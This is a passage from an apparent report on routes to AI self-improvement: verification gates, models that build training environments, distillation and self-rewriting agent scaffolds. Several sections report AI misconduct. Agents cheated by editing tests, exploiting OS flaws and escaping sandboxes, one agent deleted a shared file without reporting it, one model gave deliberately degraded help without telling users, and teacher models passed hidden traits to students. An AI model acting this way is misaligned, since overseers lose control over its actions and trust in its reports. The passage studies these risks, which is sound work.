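Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, examines how well a gate can accept safe changes while rejecting unsafe ones. Suppose the gate judges changes by a measured feature on which safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average. To accept, on average, only one in a million unsafe changes, the gate must set its threshold so high that it accepts only about 87 in a million safe ones. A gate that proves each change safe can avoid this trade-off. Scrivens tested one on GPT-2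 that accepts only changes close enough to a known safe setting. It accepted 35% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided that an estimate of the model's sensitivity to changes was correct.

This limit applies to developers who want self-improvement to stay safe. A misaligned model running its own loop would need only a check good enough to keep its capabilities rising.

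## Models that build training environments

A reward function can only score behaviour in some task, so reinforcement learning also needs a supply of tasks. For an agent, each task comes inside a training environment. A typical one for coding contains:

- **A starting state:** a copy of a software project with a bug in it, along with all the other software it needs to run.
- **Tools:** a command line and a way to edit files.
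- **Instructions:** a bug report of the kind a user might write.
- **Hidden tests:** programs, invisible to the agent, that check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works.

A fault in any of these can ruin the task. If a software package is missing, the agent can't solve the task. If the report leaves out something that the tests check for, a good solution fails. If a copy of the fix is still on the disk, the agent can find it instead of writing its own.

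Good environments are scarce because people have mostly built them by hand. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) found that the open collections for coding had at most a few thousand tasks from 11 or fewer projects. These collections often took hundreds of hours of work and several terabytes of storage. *AutoGym* (2026) argues that progress in training agents now depends more on the supply of environments than on the learning algorithm.

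DeepSeek used no new post-training algorithms for its September model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits essentially all of the gains to data and environments that were larger, more varied and easier to check. This is the company's assessment of its own training, but if it is right, a model that builds good environments could account for much of the progress in post-training without inventing a method.

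### From a draft to a usable task

The cheapest way to make a task with a known solution is to break something that works. Yang and colleagues do this with software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code:

1. An agent installs a project and runs its tests. A person checks the installation, which takes about seven minutes, and keeps the project if more than 80% of the tests pass.
2. A model or a simple program damages the code.
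3. The computer runs the tests again. The damaged version becomes a task only if at least one test that used to pass now fails.
4. A model writes a bug report based on the damage and a failing test.

The original code serves as the reference solution. The pipeline produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects, and 50.1% of the candidates remained after step 3. The pipeline cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

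Simple bugs can be as useful for training as more sophisticated ones. Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of bug by training a small model on solutions to each. Training on bugs made by mechanical edits, such as deleting a loop or changing an operator, gave a score of 8.6% on real bugs. Undoing improvements that programmers had made gave 9.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Bugs that a model inserted on purpose were less useful, at 5.7%. When the model was asked only to rewrite a function from its description, the bugs it introduced by accident gave 8.8%.

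In other kinds of work there is nothing to break, so the builder has to invent the whole situation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that receives a category such as planning a trip. It collects data on hotels, restaurants and sights, stores it in a database, and writes tools for looking things up. It then writes a simple task, a program that solves it and another that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises one of the two programs until it passes. Then it makes the task harder, for instance by adding a rule that a luxury hotel on the second day requires cheaper meals, and updates both programs. The solving program can only use the tools, so an agent without direct access to the database could solve the task too.

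DeepSeek then had its model attempt each task and kept those the model solved at least once in 100 tries. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing this filter, and one that it solves 0.1% of the time has about a 10% chance. The filter therefore discards very hard but solvable tasks along with impossible ones.

These invented environments accounted for about 5% of DeepSeek's roughly 85,000 agent tasks. The rest used real tools, such as web search, and many started from real software problems.

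The pipeline for Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, relied more on simulation. According to the guide *kimi K2*, it started with descriptions of more than 20,000 tools, created agents with different sets of these tools, wrote tasks with rubrics, and simulated conversations in which the agents did the tasks.

By 2026 the pipelines had come to divide the work among several agents. For V4.1-Flash, one DeepSeek agent decides whether a project is suitable and designs the task. A second builds it and removes any traces of the solution. Several others attempt it, and an inspector agent checks their attempts for errors, unfair tests or loopholes. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes the task and sends it through again. DeepSeek also re-examines tasks whenever a new training run uses them, since a stronger model may expose faults that earlier ones did not.

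Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, at least for simple environments. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce 1,040 verified environments for $80, or about 8 cents each, whereas a person would need hours for each one. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), which builds tasks that use browsers and desktop computers, says it is essential to test and refine each task in separate stages.

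### Gains on other tasks

Training in these environments helps models with tasks that the pipelines didn't produce. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,016 successful runs. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. None of the training tasks came from projects in that test.

*SynthTools* (2025) describes a much broader collection, with 79,925 tasks in 6,800 environments across 100 fields. Its tools are simulated, but models trained on it improved on several tests of tool use, including some that used real online services.

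In another experiment, DeepSeek took a model trained only by imitation and gave it reinforcement learning on the invented tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three outside tests of tool use, so practice with invented tools carried over to unfamiliar ones. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning only on coding and search, did not improve on those tests.

Real material may still be better where it exists. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that a model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22.0% to 64.0% after training on tasks from real projects. With the same training recipe, the tasks of Yang and colleagues did slightly worse than a much smaller set of real ones. Yang and colleagues had found that their tasks did better by about eight points when they trained on equal numbers of runs, but the model they compared theirs with used a different scaffold.

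### Matching the difficulty to the learner

Since reinforcement learning needs a mix of passes and failures, a task's value depends on how hard it is for the learner. If the learner succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The chance that a task is useful is 99% when the learner succeeds half the time, 64% at a success rate of 12%, and 8% at a success rate of 1%. At a success rate of 95%, it is about a third. As the learner improves, hard tasks become useful and easy ones stop being worth the computing time, so the supply of tasks has to keep changing.

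Simply asking a model to write a hard task doesn't work very well. *AutoGym* reports that models often write problems that are convoluted in wording but easy for similar models to solve. It proposes planning a task's structure before writing it, and adjusting the plan according to how well models do.

A task that is too hard can also be worth keeping. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to make each existing task harder, easier or different. The easier versions serve as intermediate steps toward tasks that the learner can't yet solve. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes other ways to reuse a sound environment, such as planting new faults in it or giving the agent a new goal.

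Too much practice on easy tasks can harm a model as well as waste time. Yang and colleagues found that their student model got worse when the training data contained many solutions to the same easy tasks, so they allowed at most three solutions per task.

DeepSeek also trains the model that writes the tasks. For V4.1-Flash, it rewarded the model for writing tasks that were difficult and free of serious faults. Like SEAL, which learned to write better study notes, the model gets better at producing its own training material.

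### Whether the builder has to be stronger than the learner

If a model could learn only from environments built by a stronger model, this route would let weaker models catch up but could not improve the strongest one. The evidence is easier to understand when building a task is treated separately from demonstrating how to solve it.

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mattered mostly because it produced the successful runs that the student learned to imitate. With the same scaffold, Claude scored 58.2% on SWE-bench Verified and the student scored 40.2%. This is distillation with a good supply of training tasks, and it doesn't show that a model can use its own environments to surpass its teacher.

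DeepSeek's experiment comes closer, because the learner improved through its own attempts. It also shows that a model can write tasks that it usually fails. DeepSeek used V3.2-Exp to write the tasks, and on a sample of 50, that model succeeded only 12% of the time in a single try, compared with 62% for GPT-5.

A model can build tasks that are hard for the learner because it starts with a task it has already solved and adds one constraint at a time, while the learner faces all the constraints at once. Checking a travel plan is also easier than finding one, and breaking a program is easier than repairing it.

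A weaker builder makes more mistakes. *Agent World Model* (2026) compares several models in one pipeline and reports that 99% of the environments written by Claude 4.5 had working code, against 77% for Qwen3.5. The environments were equally varied whichever model wrote them, which suggests that the variety came from the pipeline's design. At a 77% success rate, the builder needs about 1.3 attempts per working environment, which hardly matters at a few cents each. Qwen3.5's working environments also had more bugs, which is a bigger problem because a bug that blocks a correct solution teaches the learner that the solution was wrong.

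A builder doesn't seem to need to be better than the learner at the task itself, as long as running the environment exposes most of the builder's mistakes. It's harder to say how much a learner loses by building its own environments, because these experiments used different learners, tasks and training methods. People also designed the pipelines, and that work may require much of the skill.

### Work that nobody can simulate

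All of this depends on tasks that a computer can stage and grade. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most valuable work cannot be staged and graded this way, so even fully automated AI research would not quickly lead to superintelligence in every area. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving at its own tests without becoming much more capable outside them.

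He starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. Coding is unusual because programmers have left an enormous record of the work itself. For most other jobs, the written record is descriptions and advice, and learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Nobody has a large collection of step-by-step records of people raising investment for a company or negotiating with an armed group.

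One reply is that better algorithms could learn from far less data. Reed answers that this doesn't help if there is no relevant data. Another reply is that models could simulate the work. Reed objects that a model that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation rewards the right things. Even in coding, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. He also argues that some of the information doesn't exist yet. Customers reveal whether they want a product only when somebody offers it to them, so no simulator can contain the answer in advance.

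People who build environments for a living partly agree. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (Transformer, July 2026), Peter McIntyre calls human expertise the main bottleneck. His company, Trajectory Labs, supplies several leading developers and makes environments that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input. Building these environments takes expert attackers, and only a limited number are available to hire. McIntyre warns that going too fast will "just produce slop".

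Davidson is more optimistic. He told Transformer that AI systems could develop a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, mostly in digital environments, and would then need only a small amount of real data to confirm that it works elsewhere. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so such efficiency is possible. He also expects developers to overcome much of the shortage with money, and they already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell which learning algorithms were better without testing them on varied real problems.

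Developers are extending simulated practice to more kinds of work. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one pipeline that builds an environment with tasks from only the name of a field, such as flight booking, and another that starts from the US government's lists of what people do in each occupation. *Agent-R²* (2026) builds office tasks around workflows and files found on the public web. For semiconductor work, where training data is scarce, *Micius-Flash* (2026) starts from real scenarios that experts have reviewed.

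These projects show that models can build many training environments from a little real material, but most of the projects still need some. DeepSeek's newer pipeline builds many of its tasks from the work sessions and complaints of employees and partners. This dependence on the outside world is close to what Reed predicts. DeepSeek's finding that practice at coding and search did not improve general tool use is also close to Reed's prediction, although Davidson could fairly reply that he has different learning algorithms in mind from today's.

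Runaway self-improvement, though, depends more on skills like writing kernels and training code, which a model can improve without practising diplomacy. It can even practise parts of AI development in simulation. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), agents generate small datasets that follow a hidden rule, hold back some of the data as a test, and write a program to score whatever model the learning agent trains. Because the datasets are tiny, each attempt is quick.

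This covers the part of AI research with fast, clear feedback. Reed told Transformer that the rest, such as research taste and running enormous computing clusters, also takes real experience, and that gathering it would slow an intelligence explosion by years. This is a strong objection to the idea that a closed loop would soon be good at everything, but a weaker one to concerns about a loop that improves only at software, which could still be dangerous if its skills include hacking.

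### Environments that teach cheating

A flawed environment can teach the learner to cheat. Suppose a task is too hard for the learner, but in one of eight attempts the learner alters the test file so that every test passes. The average score is 0.125, so the cheating attempt counts as +0.875 and each honest failure as −0.125, and training on this task reinforces only cheating.

Filtering tasks by success rate doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. A filter that requires one success in 100 attempts should reject an impossible task, but it will accept the task if the model cheats successfully even once. A person or a model has to read the successful attempts, as DeepSeek's inspector does.

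DeepSeek's agents frequently tried to cheat during the training of V4.1-Flash. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the operating system, and others found answers through the servers that supply software packages. Agents also crashed their environments by deleting essential files, sometimes by accident. DeepSeek then restricted what each agent could access and counted a crash as a failed attempt. Without these measures, training would have rewarded some agents for breaking out of their sandboxes.

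Cheating is also common in finished models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In its hacking tests, models took prohibited shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. CyberScoop reported that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspected the cause lay in how developers train their models.

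The most recent figures come from the security startup Gray Swan, which began publishing its results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space on a shared disk. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 below are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

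| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Flawed environments are one plausible cause of these rates, but the rates don't show where the models learned to cheat. Their range suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating and that some haven't. A model building environments for its successor without human review would also have to prevent cheating, and it might share the blind spots of the successor whose attempts it inspects.

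One way to check for this is to plant loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds them to an existing set of command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. No person or other model has to notice the cheating, but the method measures only the use of the planted loopholes.

Undetected cheating can affect a successor's alignment as well as its skills. InternetUA mentions research, published by Anthropic in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If that holds generally, a model with no bad intentions could make its successor misaligned by building training environments carelessly.

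## Distillation into successors

A model can also help its successor more directly, by acting as its teacher. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The student is usually no better than the teacher, but distillation can contribute to self-improvement if something makes the teacher temporarily better than usual and the student keeps the improvement.

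### Three forms of distillation

The most informative thing a teacher can pass on is its full set of probabilities for each next token. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) gives the usual loss, which training makes as small as possible. At each position in a text, it is the sum over all tokens v of

P_teacher(v) × log(P_teacher(v) / P_student(v))

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 10%, while the student gives each 50%. The loss is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Ordinary text would give the student only the word "Canberra", not the probability to assign it or the most likely wrong answer.

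*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral used this method in pretraining. The company cut the less important parts out of a model with 24 billion parameters and trained the remaining 14 billion to match the original's probabilities. It then cut the result down further, to 8 billion and 3 billion. The new models needed 1 to 3 trillion tokens of training, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen 3, but this doesn't include the training of the 24-billion parent. The 14-billion version scored 79.4% on the exam-style test MMLU, and its parent scored 81.0%.

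In the second form of distillation, the student imitates the teacher's written answers. This works even when the student's developer can't see the teacher's probabilities. DeepSeek used it in 2025 to give small models the reasoning habits of its large R1 model. In the more recent SWE-smith project, the student learned from a stronger model's successful runs.

A student that has seen only the teacher's text gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the third form, the student gets that practice by writing the text itself while the teacher grades every token. In the example above, the student's penalty for writing "Sydney" is log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. For "Canberra" it is log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, which amounts to a reward. Pass-or-fail reinforcement learning gives only one score for the whole attempt.

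In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to combine six specialists into one student model. All six came from the same 35-billion-parameter model, and each had extra training in one area, such as general reasoning or interpreting images. Combining them took 585 GPU hours, or less than a day on 32 GPUs, not counting the compute used to train the specialists. The student's average score rose from 70.1 to 73.6, while the specialists averaged 73.7 in their own areas. The student recovered 97% of the specialists' gain, though that gain was only 3.6 points.

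Liang and colleagues also tried the other forms with the same specialists and the same number of training steps:

| What the student learned from | Share of the specialists' gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Specialists' written answers, if judged correct | 10.7% |
| Specialists' probabilities on their own answers | 24.2% |
| Specialists' probabilities on the student's attempts, basic method | 30.0% |
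| The same, with the full recipe | 97.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the details of the training recipe. The student started from an average of its own weights and the specialists', practised on questions that a specialist could answer but it could not, and gave every specialist equal influence. A frozen copy of the starting model was an extra teacher to limit forgetting. Without this copy, recovery after the main stage fell from 91.3% to 60.8%.

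The poor result for written answers probably doesn't apply everywhere, because these specialists had moved far from their common starting point. When specialists stay close to it, imitating their correct answers can recover most of the gain.

### Better teachers that make students worse

A higher-scoring model isn't always a better teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained. When they instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to about the same level.

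Li and colleagues attribute this to how the two teachers reason. Both were small R1 models with similar training, so they gave similar grades to each token of the student's text, regardless of their final scores. After further reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter teacher helped an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter student much more. In their view, a good teacher must have something new to teach and reason in a way the student can follow.

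Mistral similarly found that its larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3 was a worse teacher in pretraining than the 24-billion-parameter parent model, but that the students did benefit from a stronger teacher in post-training.

Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's grades became less reliable later in a long attempt. This could be a serious limitation for agents, whose tasks can run to dozens of steps.

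These results suggest that a successor that has already learned something new could lose it by copying its predecessor. But an improved model can pass on what it has learned using few resources, so distillation can spread gains made by other methods even if it creates none itself.

### How a student can pass its teacher

The losses above are lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so they don't train it to outperform the teacher. For the student to do better, the training signal has to be better than the teacher's ordinary performance.

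A student can become better overall than any of its teachers by learning from several specialists. For example, if one teacher scores 80 in mathematics and 50 in coding, and another scores 50 and 80, each averages 65. A student that scores 78 in both subjects has a higher average than either teacher, though it doesn't beat either one at its specialty. Several developers now build their models this way. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned from seven specialist teachers. At this stage, the teachers' probabilities were the only training signal, and nothing checked whether the student's answers were right.

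Sometimes the student even outscores a specialist. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the combined model scored 62.9 on perception and the perception specialist 61.6. The margin is small, and they don't establish its cause. The margin was much larger for Mistral's 14-billion-parameter student, which scored 67.6% on a mathematics test while its parent scored 55.8%. Even the 3-billion-parameter student scored 60.1%. Part of the explanation may be that a post-trained version of the parent is a better teacher of mathematics than the base version, as Mistral found in a separate comparison.

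A student can also become better than its teacher by training only on the teacher's correct answers, which are better than its average answer. For self-improvement, the most important method is to let the teacher spend more effort on each problem than the student will. The teacher can reason at length, use tools or make many attempts, and the student learns to produce the result directly. This lets a model teach a successor of the same size, or itself.

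### Amplify, then distil

This process can repeat. In each round, extra effort improves the model's performance (amplification), distillation trains some of that improvement into the weights, and the improved model starts the next round with the same extra effort.

Suppose a model solves each problem in a set 10% of the time in a single try. It gets eight tries, and a reliable check picks out a correct answer if there is one. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Suppose also that training closes half of the gap between one try and eight. The student then succeeds in a single try 33% of the time, and the next round starts from there:

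| Round | One try, before | Eight tries and a check | One try, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 96% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | Almost 100% | 82% |

The second round brings a larger gain than the first because a better model makes better use of its eight tries. By the third round, the gains shrink because the model can already solve nearly every problem in the set when given several tries. To keep improving, it needs harder problems and a check that still works on them.

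The example's assumption that every problem is equally hard is optimistic. If the model had no chance of solving half of them, no number of rounds would take it past 50%. The assumption that training closes half the gap is arbitrary, and the cycle depends heavily on it.

*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes a real example of the cycle's main step, in which a model writes several solutions to each problem, checks them, and trains on those that pass. The extra computation goes into making the training data, so the finished model doesn't have to repeat it for every user.

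The teacher's advantage can also come from having more information. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes on-policy self-distillation, in which a single model is both teacher and student but is given extra information as the teacher, such as a worked solution. *LoOPSD* (2026) gives the teacher extra computation instead, by using a "looped" version of the model to grade the standard version's answers. It uses reference answers only to choose the best teacher for each round.

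### Self-distillation without a check

A model can improve by training on its own answers without anyone checking them for correctness. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave a model about 10,000 programming problems and collected one answer to each. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then trained the model on the rest. After training, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters solved 55.3% of the problems in a coding test, up from 42.4%. All six models they tried improved, although the three that reason at length before answering gained only 2 to 5 points.

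This works even though the training data must have contained many wrong programs. Zhang and colleagues explain it by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "fork", several continuations are reasonable, such as a loop or a recursive call. At a "lock", only one token is right, but the model still gives some probability to wrong ones. When collecting the answers, they let the model choose only among its more likely tokens. Training on those answers reduced errors at locks while preserving variety at forks.

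As in the earlier 30-step problem, a small improvement at each step can make a long program much more likely to work, even though the model has learned nothing new about programming.

Adjusting the original model's randomness setting didn't have the same effect, since its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% at every setting tested. With five tries at each hard problem, the trained model solved 54.1% of them, up from 31.1% before training, so the training didn't merely make it repeat its most common solution. These results are encouraging for this route, but the gain looks like a one-off, because once slips are rare, another round of training has little left to remove.

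### Dispositions that pass to the student

Distillation can pass on a model's behavior as well as its capabilities, and developers often want it to. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with two teachers, one for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Mistral found that a teacher trained on human preferences produced much better students than one without that training, and that the advantage lasted after the students had their own preference training.

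A teacher's bad tendencies could presumably pass to a student in the same way, and reading the training data may not be enough to prevent this. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining lists became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, though it had never seen the instruction or any mention of cats. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, which suggests that the numbers carry a trace of the teacher's weights that only a similar model picks up.

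Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models, with 10,000 lists for each animal. They found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, but it was fragile. It appeared in Qwen and Gemma models but hardly at all in Llama 3.1. It also depended on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. With a small addition, a Qwen model's rate of answering "cat" rose from 9.5% to 39.0%. With a much larger addition, the rate fell to 1.2%, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

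The student's behavior also depended on the instruction that came before the question. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, using an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. In tests, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same instruction, 13.0% with no instruction and 0.9% with an instruction that called it Qwen. A developer who tested the student under a different instruction could easily miss the preference.

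These results make subliminal learning less worrying for a successor whose developer trains all its weights, but they don't rule it out as a danger. Cloud and colleagues found their strongest effects in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public, and Nief and colleagues tested favourite animals, trees and bands rather than harmful goals. A successor that learns from a predecessor's ordinary answers or probabilities also gets far more information about the predecessor's behaviour than it would from a list of numbers.

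This creates a problem for the argument from inability, which is supposed to hold whatever the model's goals are. If the model teaches a successor that can do research, the developer must rely on the successor's good behaviour, which may come partly from a teacher whose goals nobody needed to trust. Filters that check only whether the teacher's answers are right do little to help. The teacher can influence its successor in this way without being able to do research or intending to have any influence.

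### Developers' measures against distillation

Companies treat outsiders distilling their models as a risk. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

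According to Anthropic, besides collecting Claude's answers, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Laboratories also use such access to generate tasks for reinforcement learning. Outsiders can therefore use one model to improve another by several narrow routes at once.

Anthropic responded by using software to look for suspicious patterns, tightening account checks, and introducing changes meant to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. In June it also added classifiers to Claude Fable 5 that, according to its system card, flag distillation attempts and requests for work on frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines. Anthropic's apps send flagged requests to a weaker Opus model and notify the user, while the API blocks them by default.

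*Behold Mythos!* reports that, as a safeguard, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse help with model development without telling the user. Anthropic changed this within days, after researchers sharply criticized it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, and its disclosure doesn't measure how much the three laboratories' models improved as a result. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models. Even if the threat from outsiders is as large as Anthropic believes, the safeguards against it apply to customers and don't stop a company from using an unreleased model to teach its successor, which is the normal way to use distillation.

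## Models that rewrite their own scaffolds

An agent can improve its scaffold by editing the files around the model, without the training run that distillation needs. Chen and colleagues consider this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. It also doesn't require access to the weights, so anyone who can pay for a model's answers can try it.

### What a better scaffold adds

Suppose an agent can change a file only by rewriting the whole file, and it copies each line correctly 99.9% of the time. Its chance of copying 1,000 lines without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A tool that replaces a single line removes nearly all of this risk, although the model is no better at programming. Other scaffolds let the model make several attempts, run tests on them and keep the best.

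Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such gains as equivalent training compute. Take a model trained with compute C, and measure its performance with the improvement. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to perform equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is

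C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues' main example for agents was LATS, a scaffold that has a model search through possible actions, test its code and review its failures. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a set of short programming problems. They estimated that GPT-4 had used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so LATS helped more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. But LATS also made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce.

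These figures describe models from 2023, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others. The measure doesn't work for the many scaffolds built for tasks the model can't attempt alone, such as playing Minecraft. Later experiments have compared scaffolds and models more directly. Chen and colleagues cite work by Snell and others showing that using extra computing to revise and search for answers can help more than using it for a larger model.

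*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the company Weco AI, compared a cheap model in an elaborate scaffold with a much more expensive model in a basic one. The cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 1,858 on a set of programming-contest problems, while the expensive one, Claude Fable 5, scored 1,796. Each had $20 per run, which presumably bought the cheaper model more attempts. Nobody has converted this result into training compute, but it shows that a scaffold can still matter as much as the choice of model.

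This is one reason an argument from inability needs a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues suggested a similar buffer, in which developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the capability level they consider dangerous.

### Early self-rewriting agents

The theoretical precursor of these systems is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. For instance, a new testing tool might help one model but make another perform worse, and the only way to find out is to try it.

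STOP (2023) uses one agent to generate others and revises the first according to how well the others perform. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), or ADAS, a fixed agent designs new agents, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results in its next designs. GEPA (2025) shows that evolving only the prompts can work better than reinforcement learning. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that alternates between taking benchmarks and editing its own code.

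### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only a command line and a file editor. Each round of their method worked as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature for itself.
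3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last step lets the search continue from agents that look like failures. Two of the changes that led to the best agent at first lowered the score.

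After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues call the cost of using the models significant. The improvements were ordinary engineering, such as editing individual lines instead of whole files, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

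The changes also helped on tasks outside the search. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the original's 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, but warned that a loop that selects only for benchmark scores could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

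### AIDE²

Weco announced its own system, AIDE², in July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). One agent rewrites another, whose job is to improve programs such as the code that trains a small model. Srikanth and colleagues describe the method:

1. Start with a stripped-down version of Weco's research agent, and give it a grade.
2. Have the outer agent, Weco's production agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, read the earlier versions and their grades and rewrite the best one.
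3. Run the new version, on Gemini 3 Flash, on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and scaffold design, with a fixed budget in dollars for each.
4. Score its solutions on hidden data and average the scores to get its grade.
5. If the grade is the highest so far, use this version as the starting point for the next rewrite.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them set a new best grade. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. Two more runs produced two and four accepted rewrites, respectively.

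Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks they had not used in the selection. The numbers 47 and 85 refer to the rewrites that produced those versions.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest programming) | MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
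| Version 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Version 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Production agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

The gains clearly carried over to new tasks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection set. The weather result comes from a single task with three runs per agent. The comparison with human work is less clear, because the new versions only matched the production agent on research code, and the production agent was no better than the stripped-down one on contest programming.

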